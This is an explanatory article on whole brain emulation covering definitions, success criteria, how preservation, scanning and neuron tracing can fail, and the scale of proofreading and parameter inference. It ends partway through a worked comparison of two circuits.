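# How whole brain emulation could fail, and how likely each failure is

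## What whole brain emulation is and what would count as failure

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software, in enough detail that the software behaves as that brain would and for the same internal reasons. Many writers call the process "uploading". A single running copy is called an emulation, or in older texts an "upload" or "em". Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford, turned an idea familiar from science fiction into a technical roadmap, and much later work keeps its vocabulary. The nearest thing to an update, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), surveys the field and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal.

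What counts as a failure depends partly on why someone wants an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues mention scientists who want to understand perception and memory, clinicians who want to try out treatments quickly, and others who hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Sandberg and Bostrom add the economic value of copyable brains and the possibility of backing oneself up. A good model of a generic human cortex might be very useful to the clinician, but it would be worthless to someone who wanted a back-up of themselves.

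### Emulation and simulation

An emulation reproduces the causes inside a system as well as what the system does, while a simulation only has to match what it does. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version of this distinction. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The state changes by some rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

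Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a more capable model trained on the same diary would only produce better guesses. Questions about the diary's own contents would therefore never expose the problem.

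A new Stanford initiative aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). No matter how well the model predicts brain data, it will be a simulation, not an emulation, unless its inner workings correspond to the brain's.

Reproducing "the same causes" still requires choosing a level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most of the experts at their workshop guessed that levels four to six would be enough, a range that runs from networks of spiking neurons to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. That guess assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a cut-off somewhere between atoms and behaviour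 below which the fine detail stops mattering. Computers have such a cut-off, since a program that emulates an old machine can track its bits and ignore its electric currents. Whether brains have one is an open empirical question. Experimenters have swayed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating single neurons, so small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no cut-off exists.

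They also assume that builders need to understand only the parts of a brain, not the whole. This makes the project look much more tractable, but a team that doesn't understand the circuits it assembles has no easy way to tell what a damaged circuit was for.

An emulation can differ from the original without being faulty. Brains are noisy, and even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two otherwise identical systems do different things. An emulation's life will therefore diverge from the one the original would have led. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that the emulation stay within the range of things the original might have done under the same noise. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because anyone who knew the original saw only one of the lives it might have led.

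### What a brain map leaves out

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when their combined effect is strong enough. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it, and their strengths vary. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

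Plasticity is the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. Connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that alters how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour in different states of the body. The chemicals include dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides.

*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article on the fruit fly brain in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, compares a connectome to a wiring diagram. The diagram shows where each wire goes and how often it touches its neighbour, but not how strong the signal is at the contact, how learning changes it, or what a dose of octopamine, an insect neuromodulator, would do to the network.

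### From a living brain to a running copy

An emulation project has roughly eight steps. Researchers first record activity in the living brain and, where possible, switch chosen neurons on or off to see what each one causes. Next they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and scan the slices, usually with an electron microscope. To produce a connectome, software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct places where it has merged two cells or split one.

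To turn the map into a working model, modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses and set the numbers in them, a step called fitting. They run the model in a simulated or robotic body, in an environment that supplies sights and sounds and reacts to movement. They test it against recordings and behaviour that they held back during fitting. Finally, an operator uses the emulation, controlling the computers and deciding what happens to it.

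Preservation and slicing destroy the brain, so any measurement that requires a living brain must be taken first. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording single cells across a whole mammalian brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. For a human, modellers would therefore have to infer much of what the neurons do from their shape, wiring and molecules, or use machine learning to fill the gaps. Electron microscopy makes this harder because it shows very little about the receptors and ion channels that set a synapse's strength or a neuron's excitability.

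### How far the work has got

Mapping is well ahead of the other parts of whole brain emulation. Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for decades and have been trying to simulate the animal for more than 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. A complete map of a female fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) map both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The male map covers 166,691 neurons, according to its 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and is the largest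 brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully checked 104.

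No one has produced a faithful emulation of any animal. Models of the whole fly brain predict some responses in feeding and grooming. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a fly "upload" that a startup called Eon Systems announced in March 2026. No existing model has everything that Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, thinks any viable emulation needs. He lists the requirements in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*: the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity.

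Simulating more neurons does not help much on its own. Schons describes a 2024 run at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of normal speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The Allen Institute said in May 2026 that a human emulation is probably still a few decades away.

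A minimum definition is useful because work in this field tends to be described as more advanced than it is. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include diverse cell types, represent each neuron as at least a simple electrical unit without any shape, and run at the timescale of spikes.

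This is a low bar in two respects. The website defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of neurons, and the survey's text as at least 90%, so a human model could lack four to nine billion neurons and still qualify. The website's list also omits plasticity and neuromodulation, so a frozen emulation, whose connection strengths cannot change and which therefore cannot learn, could satisfy it. The authors say that meeting the minimum shows nothing about faithfulness, which they treat as a separate, quantitative measure.

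### Three standards that an emulation can miss

The 2008 roadmap contains a more ambitious ladder of success criteria.

| Level | Name | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | Parts list; complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components; a full high-resolution 3D image |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined into one map of the brain's objects |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic brain-like activity, such as sleep and waking states |
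| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a human role; at the limit, outsiders who know the person cannot tell the difference |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind |
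| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The original person survives as the emulation |

Three questions matter most for judging failures: whether the software runs as a working mind, whether it is the person whose brain was scanned, and whether it keeps that person's values well enough that others could trust it with power. Level 4 corresponds to a working mind and level 5 to the right person, but values have no level of their own. Sandberg and Bostrom mention memories and skills at level 5, and one might hope that values are preserved with them, but no level requires checking that they are.

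A project can produce a working mind that isn't a copy of the intended person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes low-fidelity copies that are humanlike but don't replicate anyone specific, and others that can do some human tasks but are alien in other ways. A similar problem arises with AI personality clones. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) treats likeness to a target person and general human-likeness as logically independent, since a chatbot can seem thoroughly human without resembling any particular person.

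Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if synapses store memories, missing some synapses during tracing could erase or distort those memories, leaving the emulation with something like amnesia. Its reasoning and speech might still be fine.

Even an emulation that starts from a perfect scan and matches the person could be untrustworthy. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the emulation corresponds to the real person, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too. By the same definition, a cruel person's emulation should be cruel. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* says that an emulation is more likely than other AI to have human motives, but that humans can be selfish and cruel, and their motives may not survive in a strange digital environment. Linssen and Koene also think that a person's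 personality, needs and goals could reasonably change once they no longer have a biological body.

Each of these standards tends to be harder to meet than the one before, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting those before it. For example, an emulation that has lost ten years of memories might keep the original person's decency. It would then fail as a copy but still be fairly safe to deal with.

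Sandberg and Bostrom leave aside consciousness and personal survival as poorly understood. An emulation could meet all three standards and still fail the person who hoped to survive, if it has no experiences or if the original person died rather than surviving as the emulation. Asking the emulation would not settle much. One respondent to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation of the body or brain, noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would by definition express the same enthusiasm.

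### Likelihood, detection and harm

Since nobody has attempted a human emulation, exact probabilities for particular faults would be invented. Four coarse plausibility ratings fit the evidence better, all of them for a human emulation that uses foreseeable methods:

- Already observed in existing projects. Missed synapses belong here: proofreaders have found signs of them in the map of a fruit fly larva's brain.
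- Expected unless prevented. Ordinary methods would produce the fault unless somebody took specific steps against it. An example is a model whose neurons have typical values for their cell type because nobody measured the individual's own.
- Plausible. The mechanism makes sense, but no one knows how often it would operate or how badly. The loss of a person's memories through missed synapses is in this group, even though the missed synapses themselves are a matter of record.
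- Speculative. The fault depends on something for which there is little evidence, such as brain processes that no computer could reproduce and that nevertheless affect behaviour.

A rating covers how likely a fault is to occur, not how likely anyone is to notice it. The difference matters, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose one fault gives the emulated brain seizures. It occurs in 90% of builds and testers catch it 99% of the time, so it goes undetected in 0.9% of builds. Suppose another fault leaves the emulation fluent and clever but less concerned about other people. It occurs in only 5% of builds, but testers catch it just 10% of the time, so it goes undetected in 4.5% of builds, five times as often as the seizures. A silent failure is a fault like the second one, which leaves the emulation capable and plausible, so that ordinary tests miss it.

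Harm also needs its own estimate, because it depends on what the emulation is used for. An emulation with reduced concern for others might do little damage in an isolated laboratory but could be disastrous in command of an army. Even reliable detection can come too late to prevent harm. If emulations can suffer, one that has seizures for an hour before testers shut it down has already been harmed.

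## Preserving, scanning and tracing the brain

Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that scans it badly cannot try again. Anything that decayed before the scan, or that the team did not set out to record, is permanently lost. Modelling mistakes are easier to correct, because a modeller who chooses the wrong equation for a neuron can replace it and run the model again.

Tracing mistakes are less final, because a team that has kept its images can trace the neurons again with better software. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The whole world had roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Compression has shrunk similar images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, but it can preserve cell outlines while losing finer details, such as the tiny packets of chemicals inside a synapse.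 Nobody knows yet which details an emulation needs, so Zanichelli and colleagues advise early projects to keep enough raw data to show those packets. It is plausible that a project would discard such details to save space and find years later that it needed them.

In array tomography, technicians collect the tissue slices on a wafer or tape, where they can stain and image them again. Other electron microscopy methods shave or burn away each layer after imaging it.

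### Preserving the brain

When the heart stops, brain cells lose their oxygen supply and start to break down. Chemical fixation halts this decay. Technicians pump an aldehyde such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels (perfusion), which links neighbouring proteins together so that they stay in place. For long storage, technicians can also cool the brain far below freezing. Ordinary freezing would fill the tissue with damaging ice crystals, so they first perfuse it with antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants. The cooled brain then hardens like glass (vitrification).

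Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines fixation with vitrification. It won two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The winners had to supply samples from across the brain in which neurons could be traced continuously over long distances. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports that no one has yet shown this quality of preservation throughout a human brain by any method.

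Vitrifying a brain without aldehydes tends to shrink it, which makes synapses hard to identify. A 2026 feature republished by Formosa Deportiva describes a preprint in which Greg Fahy and colleagues preserved whole rabbit brains this way and examined samples of human cortex. Shrinkage obscured the anatomy, but rehydrating the tissue reversed it. Researchers have therefore already observed this fault, but a team that knows about it may be able to undo it.

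Even perfect fixation stops all electrical activity and lets the brain's chemical gradients run down. Long-term memory probably survives this. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until their brain activity stops, with little effect on their long-term memories or personalities. Short-term memory is more likely to depend on temporary cell states, so an emulation would probably not remember the period just before preservation, a loss most people would accept.

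Some direct evidence also comes from worms. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes experiments in which trained *C. elegans* kept their learned behaviour after researchers vitrified and revived them. No independent group has repeated the result, and a finding in an animal with 300 neurons is weak evidence about a human brain.

Cooling may cause a subtler problem by removing dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, mention that these spines disappear from mature hippocampal neurons in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming. A brain kept on ice for hours before fixation could therefore plausibly reach the microscope without some of the spines that a living patient would have regrown, and the resulting map could show no sign of the loss.

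After death, delay allows cells to decay and clots and other changes to block the vessels that should carry the fixative. Respondents to the practitioners' survey estimated when it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of synapses back to their cells, assuming that cooling began within minutes of cardiac arrest. Most placed the point of even odds between 3–6 hours and 2–5 days, and the most common answer was 12–24 hours.

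Perfusion probably fails much sooner. The feature republished by Formosa Deportiva also covers a pig-brain preprint by Aurelia Song, co-founder of the preservation company Nectome. Song's method can preserve a traceable brain only if technicians start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. After that, a brain may still contain most of its wiring for hours, but technicians can no longer reliably get fixative to all of it. They could soak the brain in fixative instead, but the fluid takes a long time to reach the centre. Many of the regions that regulate emotion and motivation lie deep in the brain, so a badly soaked brain might produce an emulation that speaks normally but wants different things from the original person.

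Under current law, preservation can begin only after a declaration of death, so some delay is unavoidable. This delay is expected to cause some damage unless somebody prevents it, for example by giving the dying patient an anticoagulant and having a team at the bedside. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) found that 70.7% of the US physicians they surveyed would permit the anticoagulant heparin for this purpose. Fewer (44.3%) would let preservation begin before the heart stops in patients who have chosen assisted dying.

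### How likely experts think it is that enough survives

Three surveys have asked specialists how much a well-preserved brain retains. Andrew McKenzie, who researches brain preservation, co-wrote all three.

| Respondents | Sample | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | 312, of whom 230 finished | Would a successfully preserved brain retain enough to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median 41% |
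| Same | Same | Could an emulation reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour, using a map of its brain and recordings from other members of its species? | Median 40% |
| Same | Same | Could it do so with recordings from the same animal? | Median 62% |
| US physicians, 2025 | 334 | Would a brain preserved within minutes, and intact down to the synapses, keep a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible? | Median 25.5% |
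| Biostasis practitioners, 2025 | 22 | Would preservation be inadequate even under ideal conditions? | Mean 38% |

All of these questions assume that preservation goes well. The physicians were told to assume that biopsies show an intact brain, so worries about decay can't explain their low figure. They must doubt either that the brain's structure holds the information or that any technology could use it.

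The neuroscientists' answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% falls between the two clusters. Only 12.1% of the memory researchers invited took part, and 7.3% of a much larger group invited from a neuroscience conference. The memory researchers were less optimistic, with a median of 30% against 50% for the conference group, but only 33 of them took part and the difference could easily be due to chance.

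Most of the neuroscientists (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. But when asked what reading memories might require beyond a static snapshot, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity. Fixation might therefore destroy something memory depends on, and enough informed people take this possibility seriously that it is plausible rather than speculative.

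The practitioners also considered deaths in less ideal circumstances. On average, they gave a 36% chance that dying too far from a provider would by itself prevent revival, a 35% chance that a badly performed procedure would, and a 34% chance that a death nobody noticed in time would. Multiplying these figures would be wrong because the problems overlap. Still, someone who dies unexpectedly at home has much worse odds than the table implies.

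### Scanning the tissue

To trace a brain's wiring, a microscope must show fibres as thin as 50 nanometres and the gaps of 20 to 30 nanometres between cells at a synapse. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes avoid this limit by using electrons instead of light. In expansion microscopy, technicians still use light, but they first embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue, often by a factor of 4 to 16 and sometimes by more than 20.

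The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the times for a whole mouse brain, which follow from their scanning rates. The expansion column describes LICONN, a version of the technique published in 2025. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A few nanometres within a slice; depth depends on slice thickness, typically 5 to 100 nm | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth |
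| Speed of one microscope | 100 to 200 million voxels a second, with 91 beams | About 17 million voxels a second |
| Time for one microscope to scan a mouse brain | About 80 years | About 370 years |
| Receptor types | Not identifiable from shape | Visible if somebody labels them |
| Gap junctions | Hard to recover | Visible with a suitable label |
| Neuropeptides | Not identifiable from shape | Visible only if somebody labels them |

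Electron microscopy is faster for now, but the microscopes cost between half a million and ten million dollars each, whereas LICONN ran on a standard light microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues expect faster optics to close the speed gap. Both methods would have to scale up, because a human brain is about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain would take 30,000 electron microscopes ten years.

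An emulation project that relied on electron microscopy alone should expect its data on receptors, gap junctions and neuropeptides to be missing or incomplete. Gap junctions are channels that pass current directly from one cell to another, across a space only about 2 nanometres wide. Two synapses with different receptors can look alike but behave differently, so the images would not show that anything was missing.

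Expansion microscopy reduces the problem but does not remove it, because labels show only the molecules that researchers choose to target. One experiment from 2020 read up to 15 targets through repeated staining, but brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals. LICONN's gap-junction label marked connexin-43, a protein in the supporting cells called astrocytes, so junctions between neurons would need their own label. The first human scan would probably miss some molecule that later turned out to matter, unless earlier work on animals had shown which ones an emulation can do without. Google Research describes a forthcoming larval zebrafish dataset that covers both neural structure and molecular type across the entire brain, which could provide some of that evidence.

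Software trained on LICONN images can predict where certain synaptic proteins are from structure alone, which reduces the rounds of staining needed. Its predictions were accurate on images not used in training. On a whole human brain, though, this method would fill gaps with what is typical and could erase differences that made the person unusual.

Tissue slices can also tear, fold or disappear, and missing slices are a familiar problem in existing datasets. Expansion can stretch tissue unevenly. No one has attempted expansion at anything near the scale of a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard distortion and inconsistency between batches as unsolved problems.

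### Split and merge errors

An axon is the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals away, and dendrites are the branches that receive signals from other neurons. Tracing software has to follow both from one image to the next. It can make split errors, which break one neuron into separate pieces, and merge errors, which join pieces of different neurons into one.

An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so there are many opportunities for error. The best alignment software in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues misaligned 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, about 30 pairs along the axon would be misaligned, though not every misalignment would interrupt the trace. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) found that missing slices often cause splits. Merges tend to happen where the membranes of two cells touch.

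One merge usually does more harm than one split. Suppose two neurons each have 5,000 incoming and 5,000 outgoing synapses. If each pairing of an input with an output counts as one route for a signal, each neuron has 25 million routes. After a merge, the combined cell has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, which makes 100 million routes, and half of them never existed in the brain. If a split instead cuts off a twig with 5% of one neuron's outputs, that neuron loses 5% of its routes and the model gains no false ones.

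*Neural Reconstruction Integrity* (2017) offers a scoring rule with a similar result. Suppose that the software wrongly joins three neurons, which have a, b and c synapses. The error score for the first neuron is

(b + c) / (a + b + c),

or the share of the merged cell's synapses that really belong to the other two. If all three are the same size, each gets a score of two-thirds. A split affects only the score of the neuron that it breaks.

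The harm from an error also depends on where it occurs. A split near the base of an axon would cut off almost all of the neuron's output, which is worse than a merge with a small stray branch. Errors also build up along a fibre, and *Automatic and accurate reconstruction of long-range axonal projections* warns that a single mistake can lose an entire branch or attach it to the wrong cell.

Splits are easier to find than merges because they leave fragments with no cell body. A merge is obvious only if the result has two cell bodies, and WEBKNOSSOS's *Reconstructing connectomes from human macaque and mouse cortex with Voxelytics* describes a check for this called "soma exclusion". The check misses a neuron that has been joined to only part of another neuron's axon. *A Multi-Pass Approach to Large-Scale Connectomics* (2016) looks for X-shaped branches, which real neurons rarely have but which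 often appear where two fibres touch in passing. This method found some merges and missed others.

Fly projects therefore tend to join fragments automatically only when the software's confidence is high. *Autoproof* (2025) explains that people then review the doubtful pairs. Checking the software's work this way is called proofreading.

### Evidence from flies, mice and humans

Split and merge errors already occur in every large dataset. The human effort needed to fix them varies with the animal. Proofreading one fly brain takes tens of person-years, according to *Probe-EM* (2026). For FlyWire, the 2024 map of a female fly's brain, 30 person-years would be about 26 minutes per neuron.

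Even then, the last few percent are hard to complete. On the male fly's nervous system, *Autoproof* attached about 200,000 fragments automatically, but this raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points. Most of the leftover fragments were evidently small.

Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled. The main dataset, MICrONS, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Proofreading just the nearby axon branches of one pyramidal neuron, a common excitatory cell in the cortex, takes about 40 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully proofread only about 1,700 neurons, or 2% of the total.

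Besides tracing a neuron correctly, software must find its synapses. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* reports that in the MICrONS data, 96% of detected synapses were real, the software found 89% of those that people could see, and it assigned 98% to the right partners. At these rates, for every 1,000 real synapses, the software would miss about 110, attach about 18 to the wrong cells, and add about 37 that don't exist.

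H01, the cubic millimetre of human cortex, came from a patient's epilepsy surgery. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they proofread. That is far less than 40 hours, but the sample is only 170 micrometres thick, so many axons leave it after a short distance. In a whole brain, proofreaders would have to follow those axons to their ends.

### Automated proofreading and barcodes

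Newer software makes far fewer mistakes. PATHFINDER, which Google Research and its collaborators released in 2025, generates many ways to assemble fragments into neurons. A second model then checks, over a wider area, whether each result has a plausible shape. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality mouse images.

The wider view helps because a small patch of an image can be ambiguous. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) poses the hardest form of this problem, in which a general-purpose AI model is given three slices through one spot, each about 1.5 micrometres across, and must determine whether the marked segment is a single neuron. Specialised models do well at this kind of task. *ConnectomeBench2* describes one that matches human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying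 merges across several species. Its accuracy and the reliability of its confidence estimates get worse on data unlike its training data, which would include parts of a human brain that nobody has traced before.

Google Research has also trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neurons. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that this cut errors by 4.4%, mainly by reducing merges, and would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If effort falls in proportion to errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years even with PATHFINDER.

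Protein barcodes are another way to match fragments of a neuron. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins. They then stain the tissue and read the combination wherever a piece of the neuron appears. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if a slice between them is missing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, calls this "self-proofreading" (2024) and has presented a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus (2025).

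A neuron's barcode can be useful without being unique. Twenty-five markers that are each either present or absent give 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations, so roughly 2,400 of the brain's 80 billion neurons would share each one. This is a problem only when neurons that connect to each other have the same barcode, which Zanichelli and colleagues calculate would affect about 10 million neurons, or one in 8,000. Many of these could still be told apart by their positions.

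Getting the barcodes into the brain is harder. One promising virus reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream, and the markers can spread unevenly within a cell, so that the far end of an axon seems to have a different barcode from its cell body. Only living cells can make the barcode proteins, so a person would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death, and nobody could add barcodes to a brain already in storage.

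### The scale of a human brain

At 3.5 hours per neuron, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take

3.5 × 86 billion ≈ 300 billion hours,

or 150 million person-years at 2,000 hours a year. A million full-time proofreaders would need 150 years.

PATHFINDER greatly reduces this work, but not enough to make a human map practical. Scaling up the 3,600 person-years for a mouse by brain volume gives nearly 9 million person-years for a human. The speed quoted in Asimov Press, 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, gives almost the same total. A human map would therefore need software that works with almost no human checking. That seems achievable, given how fast the tools are improving, but any mistakes the software makes consistently would then go straight into the emulation.

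Suppose that such software got 99% of synapses right. For a brain with 170 trillion synapses, a 1% error rate leaves

0.01 × 170 trillion = 1.7 trillion

wrong synapses, or about 20 per neuron. Some estimates of the number of synapses are several times higher and would raise the number of errors in proportion. Residual errors on this scale are expected unless tools become far more accurate than those used on existing mammalian datasets.

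### Scattered and systematic errors

Whether 1.7 trillion wrong synapses would ruin an emulation depends heavily on where they are. If the software misses 1% of synapses at random, a neuron with 2,000 synapses loses about 20, and rarely fewer than 11 or more than 29. Every neuron gets slightly less input, and the balance between excitation and inhibition hardly changes. Brains may tolerate much greater losses. The practitioners' survey cites an experiment in which researchers cut whole dendritic branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the neurons still responded to much the same orientations. Memory could be more vulnerable if particular memories depend on a small number of synapses.

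If one synapse in ten is inhibitory and all the missing synapses are of this kind, the same 1% error rate removes a tenth of the brain's inhibitory synapses. This might cause seizures, which testers would notice, or a smaller change in impulse control that they could miss.

Observed error rates are already uneven in this way. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition* notes that software is less accurate for inhibitory synapses and for those on the shafts of dendrites, with precision and recall at 78 to 97% of the values for excitatory synapses or those on spines. Thin axons without an insulating sheath are the hardest fibres to trace, and they include many of the axons that release dopamine and serotonin. These uneven errors would plausibly cause a noticeable change in a person's behaviour, but nobody has run a model faithful enough to find out.

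Merges also make it wrong to assume that errors are scattered. If 1% of synapses are wrong because the software merged 1% of neurons, most neurons are untouched, but 860 million have badly scrambled connections.

Tracing software can make mistakes when a brain differs from those it was trained on. WEBKNOSSOS found that a pipeline trained on mice performed poorly on macaque and human tissue, partly because primates have fewer synapses per unit volume, though retraining helped. A similar mistake within one species would be harder to spot. Software that is biased toward plausible neuron shapes may "correct" a cell that really is unusual, and such errors would most affect an individual's rarest features.

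Teams can measure these biases by having people trace a random sample of the tissue and comparing the software's error rates across synapse types and regions. If the software missed a tenth of the inhibitory synapses, modellers could strengthen the remaining ones to restore the average level of inhibition. They would still not know which cells the missing synapses had connected unless they found those synapses in the stored images.

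## Working out how neurons behave from their wiring

Even a perfectly traced connectome could not run on a computer on its own, because it does not include the strength or timing of its connections. Modellers have to get these values elsewhere, and a model with the wrong values can still look right under ordinary conditions.

### The numbers a model needs

One of the simplest models in use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage, V:

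T × dV/dt = g − (V − V₀)

V₀ is the resting voltage, to which V returns when there is no input. T sets how quickly it returns, and g is the combined input from other neurons. Each time a connected neuron fires, g jumps by an amount w, the strength of that connection, and then fades over a few milliseconds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, V drops to a reset value, and the neuron cannot fire again for a brief refractory period.

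The connectome gives only the number of synapses behind each w, not the strength of a single synapse, the time g takes to fade, the delay before a signal arrives, the refractory period, T, or any of the voltages. Even the sign of w can be uncertain. Software can predict which chemical a fly neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits its partners, but many mammalian neurons release both kinds of chemical. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward, where some neurons release two or more of dopamine, GABA (usually inhibitory) and glutamate (usually excitatory).

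Real neurons are also not points. A multi-compartment model divides each one into segments with their own voltages. For one segment,

C × dV/dt = Σ gₖ(Eₖ − V) + Σ Gⱼ(Vⱼ − V) + I

where C is the segment's capacity to store charge and I is its synaptic input. The first sum adds up the currents through each type of ion channel, where gₖ is the conductance of type k and Eₖ is the voltage towards which it pulls the segment. The second adds the currents from neighbouring segments. The channels open and close as the voltage changes, so each gₖ needs further equations of its own.

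An electron microscopy scan shows a neuron's shape, which gives a reasonable estimate of each Gⱼ, but it doesn't show the channel conductances. A neuron with five segments and eight types of channel in each has 40 unknown conductances, so 86 billion neurons have about 3.4 trillion.

Using average parameters for each type of cell, the obvious solution, may produce a neuron that behaves like none of the real ones. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes 164 model neurons that all fired a single spike followed by a plateau, although their channel conductances varied considerably. A model built from their average conductances fired three spikes at a time. A human project would have few measurements of the individual's own cells, so wrong parameters of this kind are expected unless prevented.

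### Two circuits that match until something disturbs them

Small circuits can show why these errors are hard to detect. Suppose that a sensory signal makes neurons A and B each fire s times a second. A excites a third neuron, C, with strength a, and B inhibits it with strength b. If C's firing rate is the difference between the two inputs, then

C = a × s − b × s = (a − b) × s

or zero if that number is negative. One circuit has a = 2 and b = 1, and another has a = 5 and b = 4. They have the same neurons and the same number of synapses, so their connectomes are identical. In both of them, C fires exactly s times a second, whatever the sensory signal. The table shows what happens to C's firing rate when s is 10 and something changes the inhibition.

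| Condition | Circuit 1 (a = 2, b = 1) | Circuit 2 (a = 5, b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 |
| Inhibition a quarter stronger, as a sedative might make it | 7.5 | 0 |
| Inhibition halved | 15 | 30 |
| B silenced | 20 | 50 |

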